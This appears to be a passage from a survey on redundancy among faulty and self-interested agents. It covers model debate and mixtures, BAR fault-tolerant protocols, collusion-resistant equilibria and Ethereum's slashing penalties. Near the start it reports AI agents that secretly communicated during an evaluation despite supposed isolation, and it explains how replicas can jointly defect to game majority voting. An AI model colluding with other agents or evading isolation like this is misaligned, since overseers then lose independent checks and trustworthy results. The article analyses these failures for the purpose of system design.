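Three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. Agreement after a debate is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams built from a single model, but none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than the best single-model team. Most of these models were small, so the figures may differ for leading models.

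Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a limit on what additional models can achieve. They consider true-or-false questions on which each model is right with probability *α*. Whether a model errs depends partly on a factor common to all the models, such as the difficulty of the question, and *ρ* measures how strongly this factor correlates their errors. However many models take part, the probability of a wrong decision stays above

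Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*)/√*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If each model is right 90% of the time, this minimum is 0.5% for a *ρ* of 0.25, 3.5% for 0.5 and 7.6% for 0.8.

Turkmen and colleagues therefore recommend choosing models partly for what each adds to the group. In one medical example, a group of models from several developers with an average accuracy of 72% answered correctly, while a group averaging 81% failed because most of its GPT models made the same error. Ghanem suggests adding other kinds of checks, such as formal proofs or programs that analyse code by fixed rules, for the faults they can detect. If one method does well where another does badly, the two may fail together even less often than independent methods would.

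### A common reason to defect

Voting also assumes that replicas don't coordinate their answers, which can be difficult to ensure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated during an OpenAI evaluation the month before.

Agents may defect together even without communicating if they all gain from the same deviation. Suppose a client hires three workers at the previous section's rates, where computing costs 1 and the pay is 1.5, and pays only those who return the majority's answer. Guessing costs nothing, and the obvious guess is false. If the other two workers compute, a worker earns 0.5 by computing and nothing by guessing. If the other two guess, it earns 1.5 by making the same guess but loses 1 by computing, because they outvote it and it gets no pay. The same can happen with seven workers, since an honest worker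 would need at least three honest partners to win the vote.

A shared motive can make more agents fail than any fault bound allows, as with the three suppliers in the first section. The client then has to change the agents' incentives, for instance through audits or through penalties that rise when many agents fail together, as Ethereum's do.

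## Protocols for faulty and self-interested members together

Voting among replicas fails if too many of them share a reason to deviate, and fines have no effect on a corrupted disk or on an owner who wants to do damage. A group with both selfish and faulty members therefore needs a protocol that deals with both.

In some incentive schemes, one faulty or hostile (Byzantine) member can ruin the service. FOX, a system for sharing large files, gives every member the shortest possible download time if all of them are selfish. They cooperate because a breach would bring the system down for everyone. Li, Clement and colleagues (2006) point out in *BAR Gossip* that a single Byzantine member can therefore make FOX collapse.

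### The Byzantine, altruistic and rational model

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, proposed a model with rational members, Byzantine members and altruistic members, who follow the protocol even when they could gain by deviating. The model assumes that the designer knows what rational members want, so a member with goals unknown to the designer, such as harming other users, counts as Byzantine.

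The strictest standard for a protocol in this model is that no rational member can gain by departing from it. A weaker standard allows rational members to gain by departing from the protocol, as long as its guarantees still hold when they do.

Aiyer and colleagues allow up to (*n* − 2)/3 Byzantine members in a group of *n* and assume that all the rest are rational, so they don't rely on altruists. Members that collude count as Byzantine. A group of eleven tolerates three Byzantine members, so four colluding members exceed the limit. Each rational member values the service far more than what it puts in, and cautiously expects that the largest permitted number of Byzantine members is present and will harm it as much as possible.

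### A backup service run by its users

Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build a service whose members store each other's backups. They had three groups in mind: 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations. A trusted authority decides who may join, so a member can't create extra identities at will.

The members keep a shared record using a modified version of Castro and Liskov's algorithm. They take turns as the sender, who proposes the next entry, because a rational member has no reason to propose entries on behalf of others. If the sender is too slow, another member takes over as leader, but it can only complete the sender's proposal or record an empty entry, so it can't gain by replacing the sender. The sender doesn't help decide whether its own proposal arrived in time, because it would always want the answer to be yes. Excluding the sender from this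 decision raises the number of members needed to tolerate *f* Byzantine members from 3*f* + 1 to 3*f* + 2.

Sending messages uses bandwidth, so a rational member would like to send fewer of them. To prevent this, each member stops communicating with anyone who owes it a message. Suppose the group has five members, one of them Byzantine, and a sender needs replies from three of the other four to add anything to the record. If the sender has skipped a message to one member, that member ignores it. If the Byzantine member ignores it too, only two are left to reply, which is too few, so a cautious member won't take this risk to save one message.

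Sometimes a member can choose between two messages, and nobody can prove which one it should send. For example, when a new leader takes over, a member that has received the sender's proposal should pass it on, while one that hasn't should report a timeout. Aiyer and colleagues make the timeout report as long as the longest possible proposal, so a false report saves no bandwidth. They also discourage badly timed messages by making a member whose timeout messages arrive too early or too late send an extra message to everyone except the sender that reported the bad timing. That sender is exempt because having to receive the extra message would give it a reason not to report.

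### Proof of misbehaviour, and silence

Each backup consists of encrypted pieces stored by different members. A member that accepts a piece signs a receipt and must keep the piece for 30 days. When the owner asks for it back, the storer must return it or show that the 30 days are over or that the owner has replaced it. A member that is recovering from a crash may say so for a limited time. Any other signed answer contradicts the receipt, and the two documents together prove that the storer broke its commitment. The other members then evict the storer.

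Members also compare each other's lists of stored pieces to catch anyone using more than their share of space. These audits take effort, so each member must regularly submit either a proof of misbehaviour or a statement that it found none. The statement takes at least as much effort to send as a proof.

A member that stays silent leaves no signed message to use as evidence. If Anna complains that Ben never answered her, Ben may have ignored the request, or Anna may never have sent it. The service therefore lets Anna put her request in the shared record, of which Ben has a copy. If no reply appears there within the time limit, a week in the prototype, the other members sign a statement that Ben failed to respond. The statement counts as proof against Ben once it has *f* + 1 signatures, because at least one of them must come from a member that isn't Byzantine.

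Putting whole files through the record would use a lot of resources, so Anna records only a summary of her request and sends the file to Ben directly. If he ignores her, she puts the full request in the record, where answering takes more of his resources. Ben can expect her to do this because she can't reuse her place in the record until she submits either his reply or the full request. In a test with a 2 MB file, this shortcut reduced traffic by a factor of five and storage time by 40%.

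Adding an entry to the record took less than 60 milliseconds with five members and about 175 with 23. Castro and Liskov's algorithm needs 15 milliseconds on slower hardware. Aiyer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to digital signatures, which proofs of misbehaviour require. On a system of eleven machines, storing 100 MB took 219 seconds and recovering it after a disk failure took just under six minutes. In a group of ten that tolerates two failures, a member must contribute 1.3 GB of disk space to back up 1 GB, compared with 10 GB if every member kept a full copy.

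These overheads seem acceptable for backups. The tests don't show whether real users would comply, though, because the researchers ran all the machines themselves. The evidence for compliance is a mathematical proof that depends on assumptions about what members want.

### Trading pieces of a live video

Li and colleagues applied the same model to live video. A broadcaster sends each piece of the video to a few randomly chosen viewers, who have about ten rounds to spread it to the rest. In an ordinary gossip protocol, viewers contact random partners and give them whatever they lack, so a selfish viewer can receive everything and send nothing. BAR Gossip makes them trade:

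1. A viewer signs the number of the current round, and the signature determines its partner. The partner can verify the choice, so viewers can't contact extra partners or pick favourites.
2. The two viewers exchange lists of the pieces they hold. The one that made contact first sends a hash of its list, so neither can adapt its list to the other's.
3. They swap equal numbers of missing pieces in encrypted form. If one can offer ten pieces and the other five, each sends five.
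4. They send each other the decryption keys.

A viewer that receives its partner's key first could withhold its own. No protocol can guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party, so BAR Gossip makes withholding the key use more bandwidth than sending it. A viewer that hasn't received a key assumes the network lost it and keeps asking, up to a limit. Each request uses some of the partner's bandwidth, and the partner can stop the requests by sending the key.

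The exchange therefore needs no central authority, but the rest of the system does. If a viewer encrypts worthless data, for example, its partner passes the signed message to an auditor who works for the broadcaster, holds every viewer's private key and can have the cheater evicted.

Viewers that have fallen behind have little to trade, so BAR Gossip lets others give them recent pieces in the hope of getting older ones back. A viewer with nothing useful to return must send junk, which is larger than real data so that nobody prefers sending it. Li and colleagues could not prove that rational viewers would take part in these uneven exchanges, so they tested the alternatives on 45 machines. A viewer that never started such exchanges missed data in at least 15% to 18% of rounds, while one that followed the protocol missed data in less than 0.5%. Returning junk whenever possible gave equally good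 video but used slightly more bandwidth, 317 kilobits per second instead of 300. When 20% of viewers were Byzantine and wasted their partners' bandwidth, the others still received more than 93% of the video on time.

### The lotus-eater attack

A Byzantine member can also do harm by being generous. *The Lotus-Eater Attack* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2008) describes an attacker who gives most viewers nearly everything they need. Those viewers then have no reason to trade, and the rules of BAR Gossip don't require them to. The remaining viewers can't find partners and miss much of the video.

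Kash and colleagues simulated 250 viewers who needed at least 93% of the pieces. The attacker tried to satisfy 70% of them.

| Attacker's behaviour | Share of viewers it must control |
|---|---|
| **Contributes nothing** | 42% |
| **Gives pieces away during the exchanges that the protocol arranges** | 22% |
| **Gives pieces away at any time** | 4% |

The 4% figure is striking because an attacker with ten of the 250 viewers initially receives only a minority of the pieces. Each piece first goes to 12 random viewers, so the attacker gets it with probability 1 − 0.96¹² = 39%. But this attack works only if a software flaw lets the attacker send pieces outside the arranged exchanges. The version that needs 22% of the viewers is more realistic, though it takes a lot of bandwidth.

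The attack exploits a gap in the model because cautious members prepare for Byzantine members that harm them, but this attacker helps most of the members it deals with. Kash and colleagues call the result implicit collusion between Byzantine and rational members, which the analysis of BAR Gossip excludes.

More generosity among ordinary viewers makes the attack harder. When Kash and colleagues raised the limit on uneven exchanges from two pieces to ten, the share of viewers the attacker needed rose from 22% to 40% in one case and from 4% to 15% in another. But rational viewers may refuse such exchanges if they get too much junk in return. The service could also ban excessive gifts, but only the giver and the recipient know about a gift, and a rational recipient won't report it. The ban would therefore depend on altruistic members, and Aiyer and colleagues had designed their service to work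 without them.

### Equilibria that withstand coalitions

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone. The protocols of Aiyer, Li and their colleagues meet this standard for rational members, at least in part, but it doesn't cover members that deviate together. Abraham and others (2006) formalised a stronger requirement with two parts:

- An equilibrium is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* rational players can deviate in a way that benefits all its members.
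- It is *t*-immune if the other players do no worse than expected, whatever up to *t* Byzantine players do.

A (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium accounts for both self-interested and faulty members. Up to *k* rational players can't gain by colluding, even if up to *t* Byzantine players help them. Definitions often allow a tiny gain ε to cover the small chance that someone breaks the encryption.

2-resilience is a demanding requirement, and the prisoner's dilemma has no equilibrium that meets it. The game's only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which pays each player 1. This equilibrium is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient, because both players get 2 if they switch to cooperation together.

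Abraham and others asked when players can replace a trusted mediator with messages among themselves. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) reports that they achieved this for secret sharing among *n* players, with *k* colluding rational players and *t* Byzantine ones, when *n* > *k* + 2*t* and messages arrive within a known time. If delays can be unlimited, a later result requires *n* > 3(*k* + *t*). With *k* = 3 and *t* = 1, the minimum is six players under the first condition and thirteen under the second.

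### Paying a member to expose the coalition

Members of a payment network may gain by making its records conflict. If half the network records that a buyer paid one seller, and the other half records that the same money went to another, the buyer has spent it twice. In 2020, attackers spent about $70,000 of the cryptocurrency Bitcoin Gold twice, and did the same with $5.6 million of another, Ethereum Classic.

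Suppose a network has ten members and needs seven signatures for a decision. Three rational members and one Byzantine member form a coalition. While messages are delayed, they sign one payment with three of the six correct members and a conflicting payment with the other three. Both payments then have seven signatures. The coalition gains 90, and the three rational members split it equally. The Byzantine member takes no share because it only wants to cause the disagreement.

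TRAP treats such decisions as provisional. Every member then submits a sealed message containing either a confirmation of the decision or proof that others signed conflicting decisions. If even one coalition member submits proof, each payment has at most six confirmations, and neither becomes final. The members then open the messages. One of those who submitted proof, chosen at random, receives a reward funded by the deposits that the rest of the coalition lose.

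With a deposit of 12, the reward in this example can be 36. The table gives a rational member's average payoff if the Byzantine member doesn't submit proof.

| | Neither of the other two exposes the coalition | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay loyal** | 30 | −12 | −12 |
| **Expose the coalition** | 36 | 12 | 4 |

Exposing the coalition is better in every case if the deposit is above 10. TRAP's reward resembles the rewards for informers in Dong and colleagues' cloud contracts, but TRAP needs no trusted third party. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that some reward of this kind is necessary in their setting.

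TRAP works when the number of members, *n*, is greater than both 3*k*/2 + 3*t* and 2(*k* + *t*), where *k* is the number of rational colluders and *t* is the number of Byzantine members. With three rational colluders and one Byzantine member, nine members are enough. The paper's example of seven members, with one rational and two Byzantine, doesn't satisfy the condition, since 3/2 + 6 = 7.5. Seven members would be enough if two were rational and one were Byzantine.

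TRAP has the same two weaknesses as the cloud contracts. The reward doesn't tempt colluders that have the same owner, and colluders might use private deposits to bind each other to the collusion.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh (2026), in *SNARE*, a work in progress, adapt TRAP to networks of 5*f* + 1 members. They argue that one additional round of messages can prevent disagreement without deposits if the coalition has at most 3*f* members. In a network of 101, a final decision would need 81 confirmations. For two conflicting decisions to be final, at least 2 × 81 − 101 = 61 members would have to confirm both, so a coalition of 60 can't produce them, whatever its motives. But 21 members could stop all decisions by staying silent. For coalitions of up to about 73%, the protocol again uses rewards, with deposits below 0.5% of what the coalition could gain. Large networks need relatively small deposits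 because the reward combines many of them and more colluders must share the gain.

### Equilibria when the numbers are uncertain

Robust equilibria rarely exist, so Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, proposed a weaker concept. Each rational player chooses the strategy that gives it the most in the worst case:

maximise over *sᵢ* the minimum over *s*_F of *uᵢ*(*s*_F, *sᵢ*, *s*_others)

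Here *sᵢ* is the player's own strategy, *s*_F is what the Byzantine players do, and *s*_others is what everyone else does in equilibrium. The concept covers only players that deviate alone, but such an equilibrium exists in a large class of games.

In an example adapted from the paper, ten employees each connect to one of two servers. The slow server always gives a payoff of 1. The fast one gives 2 if at most four people use it and 0 if more do. Two employees are Byzantine and eight are rational. In equilibrium, two rational employees use the fast server, which still works if both Byzantine employees join them. A third rational employee who switched to it would risk getting 0. This equilibrium isn't robust in the stronger sense, because the third employee would gain by switching if both Byzantine employees used the slow server.

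If there were only one Byzantine employee, three rational employees could safely use the fast server, so the right strategy depends on how many employees are Byzantine, and possibly nobody knows that. Reynouard and colleagues therefore call an equilibrium globally stable if the same strategy remains an equilibrium for any numbers of Byzantine and rational players up to given limits. They call it locally stable if the strategy remains an equilibrium when those numbers change slightly.

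They apply this to blockchain members who are supposed to check transactions before approving them. Checking is costly, and each member can rely on the others to do it. Under the standard voting protocols, approving without checking is a globally stable equilibrium, while honest checking is almost never an equilibrium. Fines for visible violations make honest checking locally stable. Adding deliberately planted errors to the fines makes it globally stable, presumably because members then have errors to find even if nobody is Byzantine. For example, if checking costs 1 and one proposal in 50 contains a planted error, a fine of 50 for approving it cancels the saving from not checking.

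### Mistaken estimates of numbers and payoffs

Global stability protects a design against mistakes about the number of each type, but not against mistakes about payoffs. In the ten-member network example, the reward of 36 exceeds each rational member's share of 30. If the coalition could gain 120 instead of 90, each share would be 40, and a member that expected the others to stay loyal to the coalition would do better to stay loyal too. The same would happen if only two members shared the original 90.

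Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, a survey of game theory in cryptocurrency security, trace part of the difficulty to a difference between two fields. Security researchers usually assume an attacker will do anything within its computing power, whatever success is worth to it. Game theorists assign a value to every outcome but usually place no limit on computation. Most papers therefore analyse malicious and self-interested behaviour separately. Azouvi and Hicks also warn that a theoretical equilibrium may not predict real behaviour if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

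One example is a nursery that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. The parents treated the fine as a price for extra childcare and came even later, and they didn't return to their old habits after the nursery dropped the fine. The designers of the fine had apparently overlooked that parents already felt bad about being late.

Attackers may also have motives outside the system. Azouvi and Hicks estimated that controlling half of Bitcoin's computing power for an hour cost about $670,000 in May 2019. That cost might deter someone who hopes to spend the same $100,000 twice, but not someone who has bet a larger sum on a fall in Bitcoin's price.

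In the model of Aiyer and colleagues, a member with such a motive counts as Byzantine. A designer who is unsure about payoffs can therefore allow for more Byzantine members, but this requires a larger group. Allowing for five instead of three raises the minimum group size from 11 to 17.

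## Ethereum's forfeited deposits

Most of the protocols in the previous section are proofs or prototypes. Ethereum, the public network on which Dong and colleagues tested their cloud contracts, runs a protocol that combines voting with punishment and has billions of dollars at risk. Its voting members, called validators, each deposit at least 32 ETH, the network's currency. In May 2026, more than 900,000 validators had around 38.6 million ETH on deposit, according to CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush*. A validator is an account, so one operator may run thousands. In October 2026, after a security incident, the wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators with 523,000 ETH, or 1.4% of the May total, according to Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*.

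### Two contradictory signatures

Validators take turns proposing blocks of transactions, and they earn ETH for proposing and for voting. Each validator votes once per epoch, a period of 6.4 minutes, and its vote counts in proportion to its deposit, or stake. A vote names two checkpoints, which are blocks that mark the start of an epoch. The source is one that the network has already accepted, and the target is the one the validator wants it to accept next. The network accepts a checkpoint when validators with two thirds of the stake vote for it. The checkpoint becomes final when validators with two thirds of the stake then vote to accept the next checkpoint on top of it.

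If two conflicting checkpoints in the same epoch both become final, each had the votes of at least two thirds of the stake, so at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of the stake voted for both. The conflicting checkpoints may also belong to different epochs. If two thirds of the stake voted to move from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3, which made 2 final, a rival history avoids double votes in those epochs only if it skips both, for example with votes from checkpoint 1 to a rival checkpoint 5. At least a third of the stake must then have signed both kinds of vote.

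Each of those validators leaves behind a pair of signed messages that a correctly working validator would never produce. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's handbook on Ethereum, lists the punishable acts. Slightly simplified, they are:

- signing two different votes with the same target epoch;
- signing a vote that encloses another vote by the same validator, as 1 → 5 encloses 2 → 3;
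- proposing two different blocks for the same slot, one of the 12-second turns into which an epoch is divided.

Once a block contains the pair of contradictory signed messages, the network's software takes part of the offender's deposit and starts removing the offender from the set of validators, a penalty called slashing. Nobody has to judge what the offender intended. The backup service of Aiyer and colleagues also used contradictory signed documents as proof.

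The validator that proposes the block containing the evidence receives 1/4,096 of the offender's deposit. Ethereum's software has a provision for paying whoever finds the evidence, but a proposer could copy the report and claim the finder's reward, so the proposer gets all of it. Finding evidence therefore depends on volunteers. According to eth2book, there seem to be enough of them, and one is sufficient, so second-order free-riding does little damage here.

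Punishment also requires that an offender can't withdraw its deposit first. eth2book's *Part 3* explains that a validator can still lose its deposit for about 27 hours after it stops voting. *Electra*, the specification of the validator rules in Ethereum's 2025 Pectra upgrade, limits departing stake to 256 ETH per epoch, or 57,600 ETH a day. At that rate, a group with a third of the stake would need more than seven months to withdraw it all.

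### The price of absence

Ethereum penalizes a validator very little for missing a vote. The validator may have crashed or lost its connection, and a missed vote contradicts no other vote, so it can't help make two conflicting decisions final. In eth2book's example, with 500,000 validators, 36 days of complete absence cost 0.083 ETH in penalties. The rate falls as the total stake grows. With 38.6 million ETH staked, the same absence would cost about 0.053 ETH, or 0.0015 ETH a day. The validator also forgoes its rewards, which are worth somewhat more than the penalties.

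When validators holding more than a third of the stake are absent, the rest can't finalize new blocks. Ethereum then starts an "inactivity leak", in which penalties for absent validators grow for as long as the interruption lasts. These penalties shrink the absent validators' share of the stake until those still voting hold two thirds.

### From 0.06 ETH to the whole deposit

Slashing consists of three penalties, and all the punishable acts incur the same ones.

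1. The validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its deposit, or 0.0078 ETH out of 32.
2. About 18 days later it loses a further amount that depends on how much other stake the network has slashed. If *B* is the validator's deposit, *T* is all the stake, and *S* is the stake slashed in the 18 days before and the 18 days after the offence, the loss is the smaller of *B* and 3*SB*/*T*.
3. For about 36 days it cannot withdraw, and it pays the penalties of an absent validator whatever it does.

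The table shows this calculation for a deposit of 32 ETH, with 38.6 million ETH staked in total. The last column uses the rules in force before Pectra.

| Stake slashed | Immediate loss | Later loss | Absence penalties | Total | Total before Pectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **This validator only** | 0.0078 | 0.0001 | 0.053 | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| **1% of all stake** | 0.0078 | 0.96 | 0.053 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
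| **10% of all stake** | 0.0078 | 9.6 | 0.053 | 9.66 | 10.05 |
| **One third of all stake** | 0.0078 | All that remains | – | 32 | 32 |

With a multiplier of three, the penalty takes the whole deposit when a third of the stake is slashed, the minimum share needed to produce two conflicting final decisions. Ethereum started with a multiplier of one and raised it in two steps as operators gained experience.

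The Pectra upgrade changed penalties most for isolated offences. The immediate loss had been 1/32 of the deposit, the figure eth2book still gives. Pectra also raised the largest deposit that counts towards a validator's voting weight from 32 to 2,048 ETH, so that big operators could merge their accounts. At 1/32, a validator with the new maximum deposit would have lost 64 ETH at once for a single mistake, which the Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-7251* identified as an obstacle to merging. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) recommended an immediate loss that is fixed or grows more slowly than the deposit. The adopted rule keeps the loss proportional to the deposit but makes it 128 times smaller, so the largest validator loses 0.5 ETH.

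The later loss is no longer rounded down to a whole number of ETH. Under the old software, a validator slashed along with 1% of the stake had its later loss of 0.96 ETH rounded to zero.

### Forty validators slashed in one day

On 10 September 2025 the network slashed 40 validators that used SSV Labs' software, which lets several machines run a validator together. According to SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025), a single validator lost part of its deposit at 11:51 UTC for signing two votes for the same epoch. Logs from the machines in SSV's system contained only one of the signatures. SSV concluded that the other came from outside that system, but it was still asking the validator's owner for details when it published its account.

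At 13:17 the network slashed 39 more validators. Within eight minutes SSV established that they all belonged to one cluster, run by the same four operators. At 13:38 it contacted their owner, the staking company Ankr, which shut down the affected operators at 13:45. Two hours later Ankr confirmed that somebody had mistakenly started a parallel instance of the validators outside SSV's system during maintenance, so the same keys were signing votes in two places. The explanation of the first case rests on SSV's own logs, and SSV has an interest in clearing its product, but in the second case the owner confirmed the explanation.

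SSV gives no figure for the losses. If each validator had 32 ETH and the total stake was 38.6 million ETH, the 39 validators lost about 2.5 ETH in total, nearly all of it in absence penalties. Under the rules that Pectra had replaced that year, they would have lost about 41 ETH.

### Why a backup looks like an attack

A backup machine is ordinary redundancy for most computing services, but a validator's backup signs with the same key as the main machine, and the two don't always receive blocks at the same time. Suppose a new block reaches the first machine just before it votes and the second just after. Because a vote also names the latest block the machine has received, the two sign different votes for the same epoch, which is the first act on the list. Two identical votes would be harmless, so a backup may run unnoticed until the votes first differ.

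Validator software normally guards against signing contradictory messages. As *VC Slashing Protection* describes, it keeps a record of every vote and block it has signed and refuses to sign anything that contradicts the record. But a copy on another machine keeps a separate record, so the two copies can contradict each other even though each is consistent with its own record.

To the rest of the network, one validator appears to have sent different votes to different places. A hostile validator trying to divide the network would do the same, and the two cases can't be told apart from the messages. eth2book reports that Ethereum's designers included the penalty for proposing two blocks specifically to discourage operators from running a main and a backup machine at the same time.

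The penalties also make such a backup a poor investment. An isolated slashing costs a validator about as much as six weeks offline, and the validator must then leave the network. A day offline costs little, so a careful operator starts the second machine only when certain that the first has stopped.

eth2book attributes every known slashing except one to an operator running the same keys on two machines, perhaps to improve reliability. The exception was a proposer who attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to proposers. This is an expert's judgement and comes without a count or a list of cases. If it is right, a penalty meant for attackers has fallen almost entirely on careless operators. Edgington considers the old immediate loss unduly harsh for that reason and has argued for abolishing it. Kiln, a staking company, describes the Pectra rules as more permissive towards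 errors that don't threaten the network.

### One key on several machines

Operators can have redundancy without a second voter by splitting the validator's key into shares held by different machines. A valid signature requires a minimum number of shares. If any three of four machines can sign, the validator keeps voting when one breaks down. As with quorums of three among four replicas, a single faulty or hostile machine isn't enough to produce two contradictory votes.

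If an operator copies the validator's key to a second machine, either machine can vote alone, which makes the validator more reliable but allows the two machines to cast contradictory votes. Splitting the key among four machines provides reliability and prevents contradictory votes as long as no more than one machine fails. If two stop, the validator stops voting and pays only the small penalties for absence.

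Ankr's validators had this protection, but it covered only signatures made through the cluster. The parallel instance also had the keys and could sign without the other machines. SSV therefore advises operators to keep keys in a single environment and set up all redundancy inside the cluster. Machines can also generate their key shares jointly, so that no complete key ever exists for someone to use elsewhere by mistake.

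Four machines running the same software can still fail together. MPost's *Ethereum Foundation Uses DVT-Lite Tech To Enhance Decentralization And Streamline Validator Operations* reported in March 2026 that the Ethereum Foundation, which funds the network's development, took this into account when it set up its own validators. The foundation is depositing 72,000 ETH with split keys, and runs a mix of less common programs on machines in several regions.

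### Penalties that grow with correlation

The later loss depends on the total slashed because one double vote is harmless, while double votes by a third of the stake may be an attack. This rule also gives large operators a reason to keep their machines independent. The loss is based on the amount of ETH slashed, so an operator gains nothing by dividing its deposit among many accounts that share a fault. If one mistake had led all 17,000 of MetaMask's validators to double vote, the later penalty would have taken 4% of their deposits, about 21,000 ETH. An operator whose single validator made the same mistake alone would lose 0.2%.

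Slashings have been too small for the later penalty to matter. Ankr's 39 validators held about 0.003% of the stake, so it cost them almost nothing. According to eth2book, no slashing incurred a later penalty above zero while the multiplier was rising from one to three. The system's heaviest penalty therefore has no record of use. There may have been no attacks because it deters them, or only because nobody has seriously considered one.

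Missed votes are much more common than double votes, and they provide better evidence that one operator's validators fail together. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* counted pairs of validators under the same operator that both missed a vote in the same slot. For brief lapses there were 14.9 million such pairs, compared with 8.4 million when each validator was replaced with a random one of similar reliability. For longer outages the excess was 7%. The post calls its results preliminary and invites others to repeat the analysis.

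One proposal would extend correlated penalties to missed votes. The penalty in each slot would be multiplied by the ratio of misses in that slot to the recent average, up to a factor of four. A large operator whose connection failed would raise the factor by itself, while a small one would hardly affect it. In a simulation on past data, the change was modest. Small operators paid 1.42 times as much per validator as large ones under a flat penalty, and 1.40 times as much under the proposed one. When votes had to arrive within one slot, the proposed penalty lowered the ratio from 1.17 to 1.10.

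Replies to the proposal pointed out that a large operator can cheaply copy a well-tested set-up to new machines and keep most of its advantage. Shared software can also make unrelated operators fail together. When a program fails, a company with staff on call can switch to another within minutes, while someone running a validator at home may not notice for days. Validators in Latin America and Africa already miss votes more often because of their connections, and higher penalties might drive them out.

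Shared software is a more serious danger for slashing itself. If a fault made a program that runs a third of the stake double vote, its users would lose their whole deposits although none of them meant any harm. They could reduce the risk by choosing a less common program, but few could find the fault in advance. Validators that did nothing wrong would suffer too. D'Amato and Busa (2025), in *EIP-8045*, point out that the network may still choose slashed validators as proposers, although it rejects their blocks. With a third of the stake slashed, about a third of the slots would initially stay empty. D'Amato and Busa propose excluding slashed validators from the selection.

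### The cost of an attack and its profit

Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) make the economic case for slashing in *STAKESURE*. A network is safe from a profit-seeking attacker if the minimum cost of a successful attack exceeds the most it can earn. They put the cost of finalizing two conflicting decisions under slashing at a third of the stake. With 38.6 million ETH staked, that is about $34 billion at the October 2026 price implied by Protos' figures.

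The possible profit from an attack is harder to determine. In June 2023 Ethereum carried assets worth about $410 billion, while its validators had deposited only $33 billion. Deb and colleagues argue that this comparison overstates the danger, because an attacker can keep only what leaves the network before anyone notices. An attacker might sell ETH on an exchange, withdraw the dollars, and then produce a second final record in which the ETH never moved. The exchange can't recover the dollars. But most assets stay on the network, where users can agree which record to keep. Exchanges can lower the possible profit by waiting longer before paying out large sums.

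Without slashing, validators would still lose money if an attack destroyed the currency's value, but Deb and colleagues show why this may not deter them. Suppose a validator has 32 ETH and expects a reward of 1 ETH. An outsider offers it a bribe to join an attack that would make ETH worthless if it succeeded. The bribe is paid in dollars and, at the pre-attack price, is worth 1.1 ETH if the attack fails and 0.1 ETH if it succeeds.

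| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse the bribe** | 33 | 0 |
| **Accept it** | 33.1 | 0.1 |

Accepting the bribe is better in both cases, because a single validator barely affects the outcome and shares the fall in value whether it joins or not. Bribing validators who hold a third of the stake would cost the equivalent of about 40,000 ETH, or $110 million, and the attacker could offer even less. But the attacker would need access to more money than that, because if the attack fell just short, it would owe 1.1 ETH to each of nearly a third of the validators, about $1.2 billion in all.

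### Bribes and gains outside the network

Slashing makes validators more expensive to bribe, but how much more depends on what they expect each other to do. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, analysed two kinds of bribe. If the attacker pays only when the attack succeeds, honest voting is an equilibrium even without slashing, but so is everyone accepting the bribe. If the attacker pays for every double vote regardless of the outcome, honest voting is not an equilibrium without slashing. Slashing can make it one, but everyone accepting the bribe may remain an equilibrium.

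The second equilibrium becomes cheaper to sustain the more the attack damages the currency. A validator that expects the attack to succeed whatever it does can refuse the bribe and keep 33 ETH at the reduced price, or accept it and lose all 33. If ETH keeps half its value, the bribe has to be worth more than 16.5 ETH at the pre-attack price, and bribing a third of the stake costs about $18 billion. If ETH keeps a tenth of its value, the cost falls to $3.6 billion. Slashing takes away ETH, so it deters least when an attack would leave ETH nearly worthless.

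Ethereum's version has another weakness against bribes, because a lone offender loses only 0.06 ETH. A validator that expects nobody else to double vote would accept a bribe of 1 ETH. But the penalty rises with every validator that accepts, and it offsets a 1 ETH bribe once validators holding about 1% of the stake have accepted. An attacker that wants a third of the stake has to offer far more, or persuade validators that the attack will succeed anyway.

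Some attackers have motives that estimates of profit don't cover. They may have bet on a fall in the currency's price, as in Azouvi and Hicks's Bitcoin example, or they may run a competing network and want to draw users away from the one they attack. Slashing at least prevents them from attacking again with the same deposit. A drop in price doesn't, and it hits honest and dishonest validators equally. Slashing doesn't compensate the victims, because Ethereum destroys the slashed ETH apart from the proposer's reward. Deb and colleagues propose using the slashed ETH to insure users who would lose money in an attack.

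Slashing also requires a validator to have signed conflicting messages. Validators with more than a third of the stake could stop all final decisions by staying silent, and a larger group could exclude certain people's transactions. Neither act involves signing conflicting messages, so neither leads to slashing. The inactivity leak eventually deals with silence. For censorship, Deb and colleagues expect users to discuss the problem publicly and agree on which version of the record to follow, which takes much longer than an automatic penalty.

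### Networks that don't slash

Bitcoin can't slash its participants because they compete with computing power, and the equivalent punishment would be to destroy their machines. Cardano, like Ethereum, gives votes to those who hold its currency, but it leaves deposits unlocked. It withholds newly issued coins from those who fail to take part, which is called dilution because their share of all coins shrinks. Karakostas and colleagues describe dilution as a remedy for absence, so it serves the same purpose as Ethereum's small penalties. Cosmos combines dilution with slashing.

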